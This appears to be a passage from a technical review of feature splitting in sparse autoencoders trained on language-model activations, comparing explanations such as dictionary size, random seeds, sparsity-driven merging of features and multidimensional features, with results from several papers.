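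Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then making the swaps. Adding latents raised L0, and swapping almost always lowered it, as expected if the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer, more specialised latents at a time. The swaps' effect on the error is less clear, because the paper describes an average improvement in its main text but a general increase in error in an appendix.

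Stitching is good at finding latents that add something new but less good at identifying splits, because the reconstruction group contains near-copies and compositions as well as fine-grained latents. If 768 of the group's 879 latents were near-copies, one for each latent in the smaller dictionary, only 111 would remain for splits and everything else.

### Nearest neighbours and feature families

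In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) traced latents more simply. They trained SAEs on embeddings, with a single vector representing each of about 272,000 abstracts of astronomy papers and 153,000 of machine-learning papers. For each latent in a larger SAE, they took the latent in a smaller SAE with the most similar decoder direction as its likely origin.

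Some latents had almost identical counterparts with similar labels. The researchers call the rest novel, in a different sense from Leask and colleagues. Many of these novel latents fire on some of the same documents as their nearest neighbour and cover part of its subject, so they probably came from a split. Others are barely related to their nearest neighbour. Every latent has a nearest neighbour, however distant, so this method points to an origin even for a latent that didn't come from a split.

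The three main SAEs also differ in both dictionary size and the number of latents that can fire per abstract. The smallest has 3,072 latents and lets 16 fire, the next has 6,144 and lets 32 fire, and the largest has 9,216 and lets 64 fire. Neighbours became less similar as both numbers grew, so dictionary size may not be the only reason.

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for what they call feature families, each consisting of a broad parent latent and several narrower children in the same SAE. A family differs from a split, in which fine latents replace a coarse latent from another dictionary.

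To find families, the researchers count how often each pair of latents fires on the same abstract and adjust for how often each latent fires overall. They discard weak links, keep the strongest ones that can connect the latents without forming a loop, and point each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. A family is a latent at the top and all the latents reached by following links from it. They then remove the parents and repeat these steps to find smaller families.

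A typical family has five to seven latents. In the smallest astronomy SAE, children fired together with their parent about 11 times as often as with each other, which fits a general topic with separate subtopics. In the largest machine-learning SAE, the ratio was only 1.2, so the children overlapped with each other almost as much as with their parent. The method would also produce a hierarchy from any group of latents that often fire together, because it always puts the most frequent latent at the top.

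In these families, a broad latent exists alongside narrower ones in the same dictionary. So a researcher who finds narrow latents in a larger dictionary should check whether a broad one is still there before concluding that it has split.

### How different are two dictionaries of the same size?

Two dictionaries of different sizes usually also differ in their random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting weights. If changing the seed alone can produce different latents, some apparent splits may be caused by the seed rather than by dictionary size.

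Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two SAEs of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open model. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their seed. They matched the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared.

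Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and found that a latent reappeared in the other runs about 75% of the time on average. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size and found a match for 94% of latents.

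| Source | Model | Type of SAE | Latents | Similarity of 0.7 required in | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | L1 penalty | Several sizes | Decoder | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK | 16,384 | Decoder | About 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

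The rows differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but Paulo and Belrose tested some possible causes separately. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Pairing latents one to one gave similar results to taking each latent's nearest neighbour. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to the seed, though it compared only two seeds.

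A difference in seed can't explain the main result from stitching. Between equal-sized GPT-2 dictionaries, 6% of latents have no match, compared with 43% when the dictionary grows from 768 to 1,536 latents. For a TopK SAE like the one for Pythia, however, 58% of latents would have no match even if the dictionary size stayed the same.

Unmatched latents can also have convincing labels. In one of the Pythia SAEs, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its firing well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on small groups of characters inside longer words. In a larger dictionary, the first latent would have looked like a product of splitting "legal text", but here a new seed was enough to produce it.

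Fine latents are probably more at risk of this mistake than coarse ones, because they fire less often. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents were the least likely to appear in other runs, although some frequent latents were also unique to one run. In the GPT-2 experiments, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. The unstable ones mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction.

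Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable latents differ individually between runs but together occupy much the same region of activation space, so these latents aren't just noise. The SAEs seem to divide a shared region in different ways. This suggests that the fine latents from a split may be reproducible as a group even if no single one is.

The seed may also affect comparisons that use Gemma Scope. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had initialized every SAE in the collection with the same seed, which could make its dictionaries look more alike than independently trained ones. It isn't clear how much this affects comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes, such as the two that Leask and colleagues stitched.

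Retraining both dictionaries with several seeds would be a more convincing test for a split. If the split is real, the coarse latent should keep appearing in the small dictionaries, and the fine latents, or at least the region they share, should keep appearing in the large ones.

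## Does splitting reveal the model's distinctions or does training create them?

Retraining with new seeds can show that a split is reproducible. But every run uses the same kind of loss, so a bias in the loss could produce the same misleading split each time. Bricken and colleagues note that latents that recur across models might still come from dictionary learning, if it produces them consistently. The fine latents could be distinctions that the language model makes, or combinations of simpler features that the SAE represents with one latent because that gives a lower loss.

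### Two explanations of "the" in mathematics

Bricken and colleagues favour the view that the model makes these distinctions. They conjecture that the model's "true features" are very specific, and that related features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. For example, a model might have several features for full stops in different contexts, all of which make a space and a capital letter more likely to come next. A small dictionary represents these related features with one latent, and each larger dictionary gets closer to the model's own features.

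Demian Till offered another explanation in a LessWrong post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024). Till defines a true feature as a direction that has one meaning, affects what the model does and is atomic, so it isn't just a sum of other features. Suppose the model has separate true features for the word "the", mathematical prose and topology. All three are present on "the" in a topology textbook. An SAE could fire three latents there or, more sparsely, a single latent for the whole combination.

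Till argues that the sparsity penalty favours latents that represent combinations of the model's features. A small dictionary has room only for common combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose. A larger one can add "the" in topology and "the" in abstract algebra. The latents become narrower even though the model's features stay the same. Their directions are similar because each contains the direction for "the". Once the combinations cover every context in which "the" appears, a latent for "the" alone is redundant. This would explain why a broad latent disappears when narrow ones appear, which the rarity of concepts doesn't explain by itself.

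Both explanations predict clusters of similar latents that get narrower as the dictionary grows, but they differ on which dictionary is closer to the model. If Till is right, a larger dictionary can be a worse guide to the model's features than a smaller one. It may also miss rare features, because common combinations take up the latents that could have represented them. The missing London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary fit this idea, but they could equally mean the dictionary was still too small.

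### What merging saves

Leask and colleagues illustrate the incentive with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape has six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A dictionary with a latent for every colour-shape pair has nine, but only one fires. The nine-latent dictionary is sparser but has no latent for blue, so a researcher who studied only that dictionary might conclude that the model has no feature for blue.

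A dictionary of six latents can't hold all nine pairs, so this kind of merging becomes possible only as the dictionary grows. The number of latents it needs also rises quickly. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, representing each colour and shape separately takes 40 latents, while representing every pair takes 400.

The L1 penalty rewards merging even when the reconstruction is equally good. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose that both features are present at strength 1, so the activation is $d_1 + d_2$. Two separate latents each fire at 1, for a total of 2. A merged latent must also have a direction of length one, so it points along $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and fires at $\sqrt{2}$:

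$$d_1 + d_2 = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, but merging the latents reduces their total activation from 2 to about 1.41, because the diagonal of a unit square is shorter than two of its sides. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.57.

That saving assumes the two features always occur in the same proportion. If blue is present at strength 1 and square at strength 2, the merged latent can at best rebuild 1.5 of each, with a squared error of 0.5, while separate latents rebuild the activation exactly. Merging then helps only if the gain in sparsity outweighs the added error. Till suggests that a large dictionary might learn several latents for the same combination in different proportions, which would look like very fine splits with almost the same meaning.

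### Merging in a network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Anders, Neo and colleagues tested Till's argument on a tiny network whose features they had chosen. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), each input contained one feature from each of two pairs. The network compressed the four features into two dimensions by giving the members of each pair opposite directions. When the researchers trained SAEs on these activations, most of the latents pointed diagonally between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other, so they represented combinations. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the penalty didn't reliably prevent this.

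Commenters on the post objected that nothing in the activations favored the original directions. In one version of the experiment, the two features in an input always had equal strength, so every activation lay exactly on a diagonal. The diagonals were arguably the real features of that data, and Anders agreed.

The results are harder to dismiss for a version in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature, because those inputs lie along the original directions. The SAEs found the original features more often in this version, but still not consistently. Till noticed that many of the SAEs had failed to reach even the lowest loss available to them, so some of these failures may come from training in such a small space. Two pairs are also a special case, with four features and four combinations, so an SAE can learn the combinations without extra latents. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to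 recover the original features when there are many more possible combinations and each is rare. The experiment shows that SAEs can learn combinations, but not how often they do so in a language model.

Till proposed testing this in real models by adding a penalty for latents with similar directions. If the true features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should do little harm to the reconstruction and should free latents for features the SAE had missed. If the true features are clustered, the reconstruction should get much worse. One commenter tried this on a one-layer model with a dictionary of 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to 18. The penalty didn't help in the toy network, where the diagonal directions are as far apart as the original ones.

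Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalizes combinations more directly. A second, small SAE is trained alongside the main one to rebuild its decoder directions from a few shared parts, and the main SAE is penalized for directions that are easy to rebuild. On GPT-2 large, Levinson's index of how much the latents blend together fell by 7.5%. Substituting this SAE's reconstruction raised the language model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. This small difference slightly supports Till's view, since an SAE seems able to do without some of its overlapping directions. But the reduction in blending was small too, and a stronger penalty might raise the loss much more.

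### Taking latents apart

If fine latents are combinations, it should be possible to break them into parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained to rebuild the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a language model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them on average to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries.

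| Latent | What its meta-latents represent |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words that start with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words that start with R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Most of these parts make sense, but not all of them are components of the concept. California is related to Android only through the companies based there. The first letters of "Einstein" and "rugby" suggest that these latents carry information about the word as well as its meaning.

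To check the decompositions, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, label the latents and the meta-latents. They then gave it the labels of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latent labels fitted them best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong answers were random latents from the dictionary, which made the test fairly easy. For example, the labels "scientist" and "German" would be enough to tell a latent for Einstein from one for semicolons, but not from one for Max Planck.

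Many of the meta-latents also closely matched latents in a small ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. The large dictionary's latents can therefore be approximated by adding up latents much like those in a small one, as Till's explanation predicts.

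The approximation is rough, though. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the unexplained part of a direction is typically about two-thirds as long as the direction itself. This remainder might include something specific to Einstein that no sum of shared parts can reproduce, in which case the Einstein latent would be at least partly a basic unit. It might contain further parts that a larger meta-SAE could find, or noise from training the original SAE. The 55.47% is an average over the whole dictionary, so we can't tell from it how completely the meta-SAE breaks down the Einstein latent.

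Even the explained half is compatible with Anthropic's conjecture. If the true features form tight clusters, their directions overlap, and a meta-SAE would find a common direction for each cluster even if the model had no feature in that direction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) does the reverse, treating latents from a very large dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and writing the directions of smaller dictionaries as "molecules" made from them. Being able to build one set of directions from another doesn't show which set the model uses. Meta-SAEs are also trained for sparsity, so meta-latents could themselves be combinations.

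Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether such a list exists.

### When is a narrower latent worth having?

Some splits may be useful even if others are wasteful. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to tell them apart by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate an SAE's account of an activation to someone who already has the decoder. For each latent that fires, the message must identify the latent and give its strength. With a dictionary of $D$ latents and $B$ bits for each strength, the length is at most about

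$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the raw activation's 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could also have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would fire at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because it multiplies the bits for the latent's strength by the bits for its identity instead of adding them.) Beyond a certain point, a sparser code with a larger dictionary makes the description longer.

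The same reasoning applies to a single split. Suppose features A and B are each either present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for A and one for B, or three latents: A without B, B without A, and both together. Both versions give the same reconstruction, but the three-latent version has a lower L0 because one latent fires instead of two whenever A and B occur together.

Description length doesn't always favour the third latent. If something happens with probability $p$, reporting whether it happened takes on average

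$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, and the description length is the sum of this quantity over the latents. In the table, A and B each occur on 10% of tokens.

| A and B occur together on | L0 with two latents | L0 with three latents | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens, as expected by chance | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

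If A and B are unrelated, the latent for "A and B" lowers L0 but makes the description longer, so the split is wasteful. If they usually occur together, the extra latent shortens the description by more than a quarter. The description is the same length with or without the extra latent when A and B occur together on slightly less than 2.5% of tokens.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the full criterion on SAEs for images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries that reconstructed the images equally well. The shortest description came from a dictionary whose latents represented pen strokes. Sparser, wider dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments that were hard to interpret.

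This criterion rules out some absurdly narrow dictionaries, but it measures how efficiently an SAE describes the activations, and the most efficient description may not match how the model uses them. For example, it favors a joint latent for two features that nearly always occur together, even if the model processes them separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite the many latents for "P" in Anthropic's one-layer model as an example of undesirable splitting, while Bricken and colleagues think these latents are closer to the model's real features than a single "P" latent would be. Counting bits could show which set is more compact, but not which is closer to the model's real features.

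### Sparsity one input at a time

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trace the problem to L1 and TopK being applied to each input separately. The sparsest choice is a latent for "blue square" when the input is a blue square, and a latent for "blue circle" when it is a blue circle. Because the loss never compares the two inputs, it doesn't reward an SAE for representing blue with the same latent in both. The concept ends up scattered across several latents, and which one fires depends on what else is in the input.

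Jin and colleagues prove a version of this for two latents. If two perpendicular features have strengths $a$ and $b$, separate latents have an L1 penalty of $a + b$, while a merged latent has a penalty of only $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. TopK also rewards merging, because it reduces the number of active latents from two to one, which frees a place for another latent that can lower the reconstruction error.

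The proof assumes that the merged latent reconstructs the activation equally well. As in the example of blue at strength 1 and square at strength 2, this is exactly true only when the features keep the same proportion. Jin and colleagues also assume that the model uses the broad concept, so that separate latents for algebra and geometry hide a "mathematics" feature. Their argument shows how training would fragment such a feature if the model had one. They explain absorption the same way, where a broad latent survives but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. They report fewer splits after adding a loss term that compares inputs.

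A feature may also split because it has more than one dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that a feature must split if it has more dimensions than latents that can fire for it at once and the reconstruction error has to be low. For example, a feature might be able to point anywhere in a plane, while the SAE can use only one latent for it at a time. With four evenly spaced decoder directions, the squared error can reach 50% of the activation's squared length. With eight it can reach 15%, and with 16 about 4%. The SAE can keep reducing the error by adding narrower latents, though none of them is a feature of the model or a combination of simpler ones. If two latents could fire at once, four directions would be enough for an exact reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues had wondered whether features like this explained why their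 latents kept splitting.

### What next-word predictions can settle

Anthropic's best evidence that splits reflect distinctions in the model is that the fine latents for "the" predict different words in different subjects. An arbitrary division of the text would be unlikely to produce such a sensible pattern.

But combinations would produce it too. A latent's logit weights are its decoder direction times the output weights $W$, and this multiplication preserves sums:

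$$W(d_{\text{the}} + d_{\text{physics}}) = W d_{\text{the}} + W d_{\text{physics}}$$

If the model has one feature for "the" and another for physics, a latent that merges them will raise the probability of words that are likely both after "the" and in physics text, such as "Lagrangian". The latent would reflect a real difference between physics and other subjects without being a basic unit of the model.

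Bricken and colleagues discuss this possibility. They call a code local if it has a separate unit for "the" in physics, and compositional if it represents "the" and physics independently. They concede that the L1 penalty may be pushing SAEs too far towards local codes, which are sparser. They still expect the model to use a local code to some extent, because it allows sharper predictions. Suppose that "the" adds 2 to the score of "Lagrangian" as the next word, and a physics context adds 3. Two independent features can then add only 5. If the best prediction requires adding 7, the model needs something specific to "the" in physics.

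A more decisive test would compare a fine latent's logit weights with the sum of the weights for its supposed parts. If the fine latent consistently raised certain words by more than the sum, that would be evidence for a feature specific to the combination. A list of favoured words can't distinguish such a feature from a sum of its parts. Till suggests a similar check of whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is approximately a sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose.

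The answer may also vary from split to split, even within base64. The digit latent makes another digit less likely to come next, but the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits in any kind of text. The model could have a general feature for single digits with this effect, and the latent could combine that feature with base64. The latent for base64 that encodes ASCII is harder to explain this way. The question of whether a string decodes to ordinary text arises only within base64, so there is no obvious independent feature for the SAE to have merged with it. This latent is a better candidate for a distinction that the model itself makes, unless it responds to a few common groups of characters.

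## What geometry links a coarse latent to the fine ones?

If a fine latent combines a broad feature with something more specific, its decoder direction should have a component along the broad latent's direction. If it instead marks a position on a continuous scale, such as temperature or the time of year, its direction should lie between those of its neighbours. The angles between decoder directions are therefore evidence about what kind of split occurred, though they are easy to misread.

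### Clusters on a flat map

Bricken and colleagues found that latents with related meanings have small angles between their decoder directions. They mapped all 512 latents of A/0 and all 4,096 latents of A/1 together in two dimensions using UMAP, an algorithm that places vectors on a plane and keeps close neighbours near one another. Related latents from the two dictionaries form clusters, so a coarse latent can appear among the finer ones that resemble it.

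The map is useful for finding candidate splits but poor for studying them, because a page has only two dimensions. Suppose ten fine latents are all 60° apart. At most three points on a page can be equally far from each other, so UMAP must place some of the ten closer together than others, and a reader may see subgroups that don't exist. Distances between clusters also mean little, and the map can't show whether a fine direction contains the coarse one.

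### A shared direction plus something extra

In the simplest model of a split, the coarse latent has direction $p$, and each fine latent adds something of its own:

$$f_i = p + r\,c_i$$

Here $p$ and all the $c_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length one, and $r$ is the strength of the specific part relative to the shared part. For "legal text", $p$ would be what all legal passages have in common, $c_1$ what is peculiar to case citations and $c_2$ what is peculiar to contract clauses. Each $f_i$ has length $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, and its dot product with $p$ is 1. Two siblings, meaning two fine latents from the same split, also have a dot product of 1, because they share only $p$. This gives

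$$\cos(p, f_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad \cos(f_i, f_j) = \frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

The cosine between siblings is the square of the cosine between coarse and fine.

| $r$ | Cosine between coarse and fine | Angle | Cosine between siblings | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 27° | 0.80 | 37° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.50 | 60° |
| 2 | 0.45 | 63° | 0.20 | 78° |

Leask and colleagues used a matching threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2, which corresponds to an $r$ of 1.02. If the specific part is any stronger than that, the fine latent falls below the threshold, so the method counts it as novel and misses the split, even though the latent contains the whole of $p$.

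The model may also explain why the threshold for GPT-2 fell where it did. Suppose the activation is $p + r\,c_1$ and the small dictionary has only $p$. Its reconstruction leaves a squared error of $r^2$. If we add the fine latent and keep the coarse one, the reconstruction is $2p + r\,c_1$, with a squared error of 1. Adding the fine latent therefore lowers the error exactly when $r$ is above 1, or when the cosine between the two latents is below 0.71. So stitching can correctly identify a latent that lowers the error, but calling that latent "novel" is misleading when it split from the coarse one. The model doesn't explain why the threshold for Gemma 2 2B was a cosine of about 0.4, which corresponds to an $r$ of 2.3. Real activations contain other features, and other latents may already supply part of $c_1$.

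A high cosine can mislead in the opposite direction. A coarse latent halfway between two unrelated, perpendicular fine ones has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just as if $r$ were 1. The siblings give it away, because their cosine is 0 and not 0.5. More generally, if two fine latents both have a cosine of $a$ with the coarse one, then

$$\cos(f_i, f_j) = a^2 + (1-a^2)\cos(c_i, c_j)$$

If the sibling cosine is close to $a^2$, the fine latents share the coarse direction and are otherwise unrelated. If it is well below $a^2$, the coarse direction may be little more than an average. If it is well above $a^2$, the siblings share something that the coarse latent lacks. A researcher who measures only coarse–fine cosines can't tell these cases apart.

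### Right angles in a hierarchy of concepts

The simple model assumes that the specific part is perpendicular to the shared part. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect this. They start from what a direction ought to do. Suppose the dot product of a vector with the "animal" direction $p$ measures how strongly the vector represents an animal. A bird is no less an animal than animals in general, so moving from "animal" to "bird", with vector $b$, shouldn't change the measurement:

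$$p \cdot b = p \cdot p, \quad\text{so}\quad p \cdot (b - p) = 0$$

The step from a parent to its child is perpendicular to the parent. By the same reasoning, a step from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without making an animal more or less likely. Park and colleagues also conclude that the members of a simple category form a simplex, a shape like a triangle or tetrahedron with one corner per member.

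Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into categories and subcategories, and report similar results for LLaMA-3. Two things make it hard to apply the result to SAEs. The right angles hold after a particular rescaling of the space, so raw decoder directions may not show them. Park and colleagues also studied the unembedding layer, which turns the model's final activation into scores for next tokens, while most SAEs work on earlier activations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method covers only single-token concepts, which leaves out "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player, and studies such cases in the intermediate layers.

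*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, raises a more serious objection. It argues that the right angles and simplex-based shapes appear almost everywhere, including where there is no hierarchy to explain them. For example, take four unrelated words, represented by perpendicular vectors of length one, and let the vector for any set of words be the average of their vectors. The whole set has the vector (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the first two words have (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from the whole set to the pair is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to the vector for the whole set. Any four unrelated words would give the same result. Most pairs of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the example is plausible.

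The sibling test from the previous section works better here. The vector for the last two words is (0, 0, ½, ½), which has a cosine of 0 with the vector for the first two, although each has a cosine of 0.71 with the vector for all four. If all four words shared a component, the vectors for the two pairs would have a positive cosine.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the hierarchical geometry is real but offer a simpler explanation. They start with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. Words that are close in WordNet occur together more often. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". They measured how far each pair's co-occurrence exceeds chance and found that this excess falls roughly exponentially with the number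 of steps between the words in WordNet's hierarchy. In the idealized version of their theory, the excess equals the dot product of the two word vectors.

In their fitted curve, the dot product falls to about 0.29 of its value with each step. "Animal" and "bird" are one step apart, so their cosine is 0.29. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", so their cosine is 0.29², or about 0.08. The sibling cosine is again the square of the parent–child cosine, as in the simple model with an $r$ of about 3.3, even though the only input here is how often words occur together.

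Nava and Wyart also prove that the directions in which such vectors vary most separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In their tree of organisms, plants separate from animals before birds separate from fish. In the fitted curve, the plant–animal split has about one and a half times the variance of the bird–fish split. If activations have a similar structure, an SAE with few latents would reduce its error most by learning the broad division, and a larger one could also learn the finer ones. That would explain why latents split from coarse to fine. The same pattern appeared in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, so a language model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchy to produce it. So finding that decoder directions fit a hierarchy doesn't show that the model uses the parent concept as a separate feature.

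### When the parent is a plane

The coarse latents described so far each have a single direction, but some features need more than one. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Seyed Arshan Dalili and Mehrdad Mahdavi of Pennsylvania State University, gives days and months as examples. In Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, activations for the names of months lie in a ring. Moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts.

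In the earlier example, a feature has fixed length and can point anywhere in a plane, so its values form a circle. If only one latent can fire for it, the smallest possible error is $\sin\theta$ times the activation's length, where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the nearest decoder direction. To keep the error below 10% of that length, $\theta$ can be at most 5.7°. Each direction then covers 11.5° of the circle, so the SAE needs 32 directions. To keep the error below 5%, it needs 63.

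If two latents can fire together, three directions 120° apart are enough for a perfect reconstruction, because every point on the circle lies between two of them. Two directions would be enough if latents could be negative, but ReLU prevents that. The same feature can therefore take up 3 latents or 63, depending on the error and sparsity the researcher asks for, not on the language model.

These fine latents don't fit the simple model of a split. With 32 directions, neighbours have a cosine of 0.98 and opposite ones a cosine of −1. They have no shared direction, so no single coarse latent could represent them all. A small dictionary might have four latents, each covering a quarter of the circle, and a larger dictionary would divide each quarter into narrower arcs. Someone reading the labels might see "spring" split into "March", "April" and "May" and mistake this for a hierarchy.

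### Why the number of directions can explode

Dalili and Mahdavi generalize the circle to features with any number of dimensions. Suppose a feature has $d$ dimensions and length $t$, and up to $k$ latents can fire for it. If the error must never exceed $\varepsilon$ and $k$ is smaller than $d$, the number of directions $N$ has to satisfy

$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The proof compares areas. The possible activations lie on a sphere. Any $k$ decoder directions can reconstruct only what lies in the flat subspace they span, so the activations they reconstruct well enough form a thin band around that subspace. The band's area shrinks in proportion to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ directions offers at most about $N^k$ such subspaces, up to a constant factor. For the bands to cover all the feature's values,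 $N^k$ times the area of one band has to exceed a fixed amount, and solving for $N$ gives the bound.

| Dimensions of the feature | Latents that can fire for it | When the allowed error halves, the bound grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 512 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |

If ten latents can fire for a ten-dimensional feature, ten perpendicular directions are enough and the explosion disappears. (The theorem allows negative latent values, so it counts ten here where a real SAE would need at least eleven. For the circle at 10% error, negative values would reduce 32 directions to 16.)

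The bound and the claim that splitting is unavoidable both assume that the feature's values fill a continuous patch of the sphere. If every mention of a given day produced the same activation, seven latents would reconstruct the days perfectly and splitting would stop there. Real activations for "Monday" vary with context, but it's an open question how much of that variation belongs to the feature for days rather than to other features on the same token.

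Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of the sparsity limit on artificial activations, each the sum of four features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents. When 64 latents could fire, an average of 16 per feature present, a 16-dimensional feature took up about 32 latents, two per dimension, with one for positive values and one for negative. When only 32 could fire, a 16-dimensional feature took up 647 latents, and the SAE still reconstructed it badly, explaining 47% of its variance, down from 93%. Four-dimensional features took up about eight latents in both cases. Making a code sparser can therefore split high-dimensional features without splitting low-dimensional ones, which is another reason to hold sparsity constant when comparing dictionary sizes.

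The L1 penalty may cause splitting even when more latents are allowed to fire. Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular directions that span a feature's plane. Dalili and Mahdavi use a loss that halves the squared error, so the penalty lowers the value of each active latent by exactly $\lambda$. If both latents are active, this leaves an error of $\lambda$ along each direction, which combine into a diagonal error of length $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$. A new latent pointing along the diagonal initially reduces the reconstruction error by $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ per unit of activation, while the penalty increases by only $\lambda$ per unit. Adding the latent therefore lowers the total loss, even though the dictionary could already represent everything in the plane.

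The same holds for any new direction within the feature's space, provided $\lambda$ isn't too large. Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary with a duplicate of one of its latents. Turning the duplicate slightly towards another direction in the space lowers the loss, so the loss favors turning a spare copy of a coarse latent into a finer one. This resembles the argument that L1 rewards merging separate features, except that here there is only one feature. The proof assumes that latents always take the best possible values, which a trained encoder only approximates, and it doesn't apply to TopK.

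### Giving a latent more than one direction

Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware SAE (SASA) that chooses among groups of latents, each with several decoder directions. For each activation, the encoder keeps the few groups with the strongest total response and sets the rest to zero. Using more directions within a chosen group doesn't count against this limit, so training doesn't reward covering a ring with separate latents. A further penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within a group.

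For GPT-2 small, they trained 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. They compared these groups with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same number of directions and the same number active. Each row of the table gives the best result of the three.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Telling which member of a family is present, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
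| Words for which a letter's main latents are silent and another carries the letter (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Share of the model's predictive performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Predicting from a written label when a latent or group fires | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The groups keep related values together, but reconstruction is somewhat worse and the groups are harder to describe in a phrase. One group, for example, responds to days, months, years and seasons.

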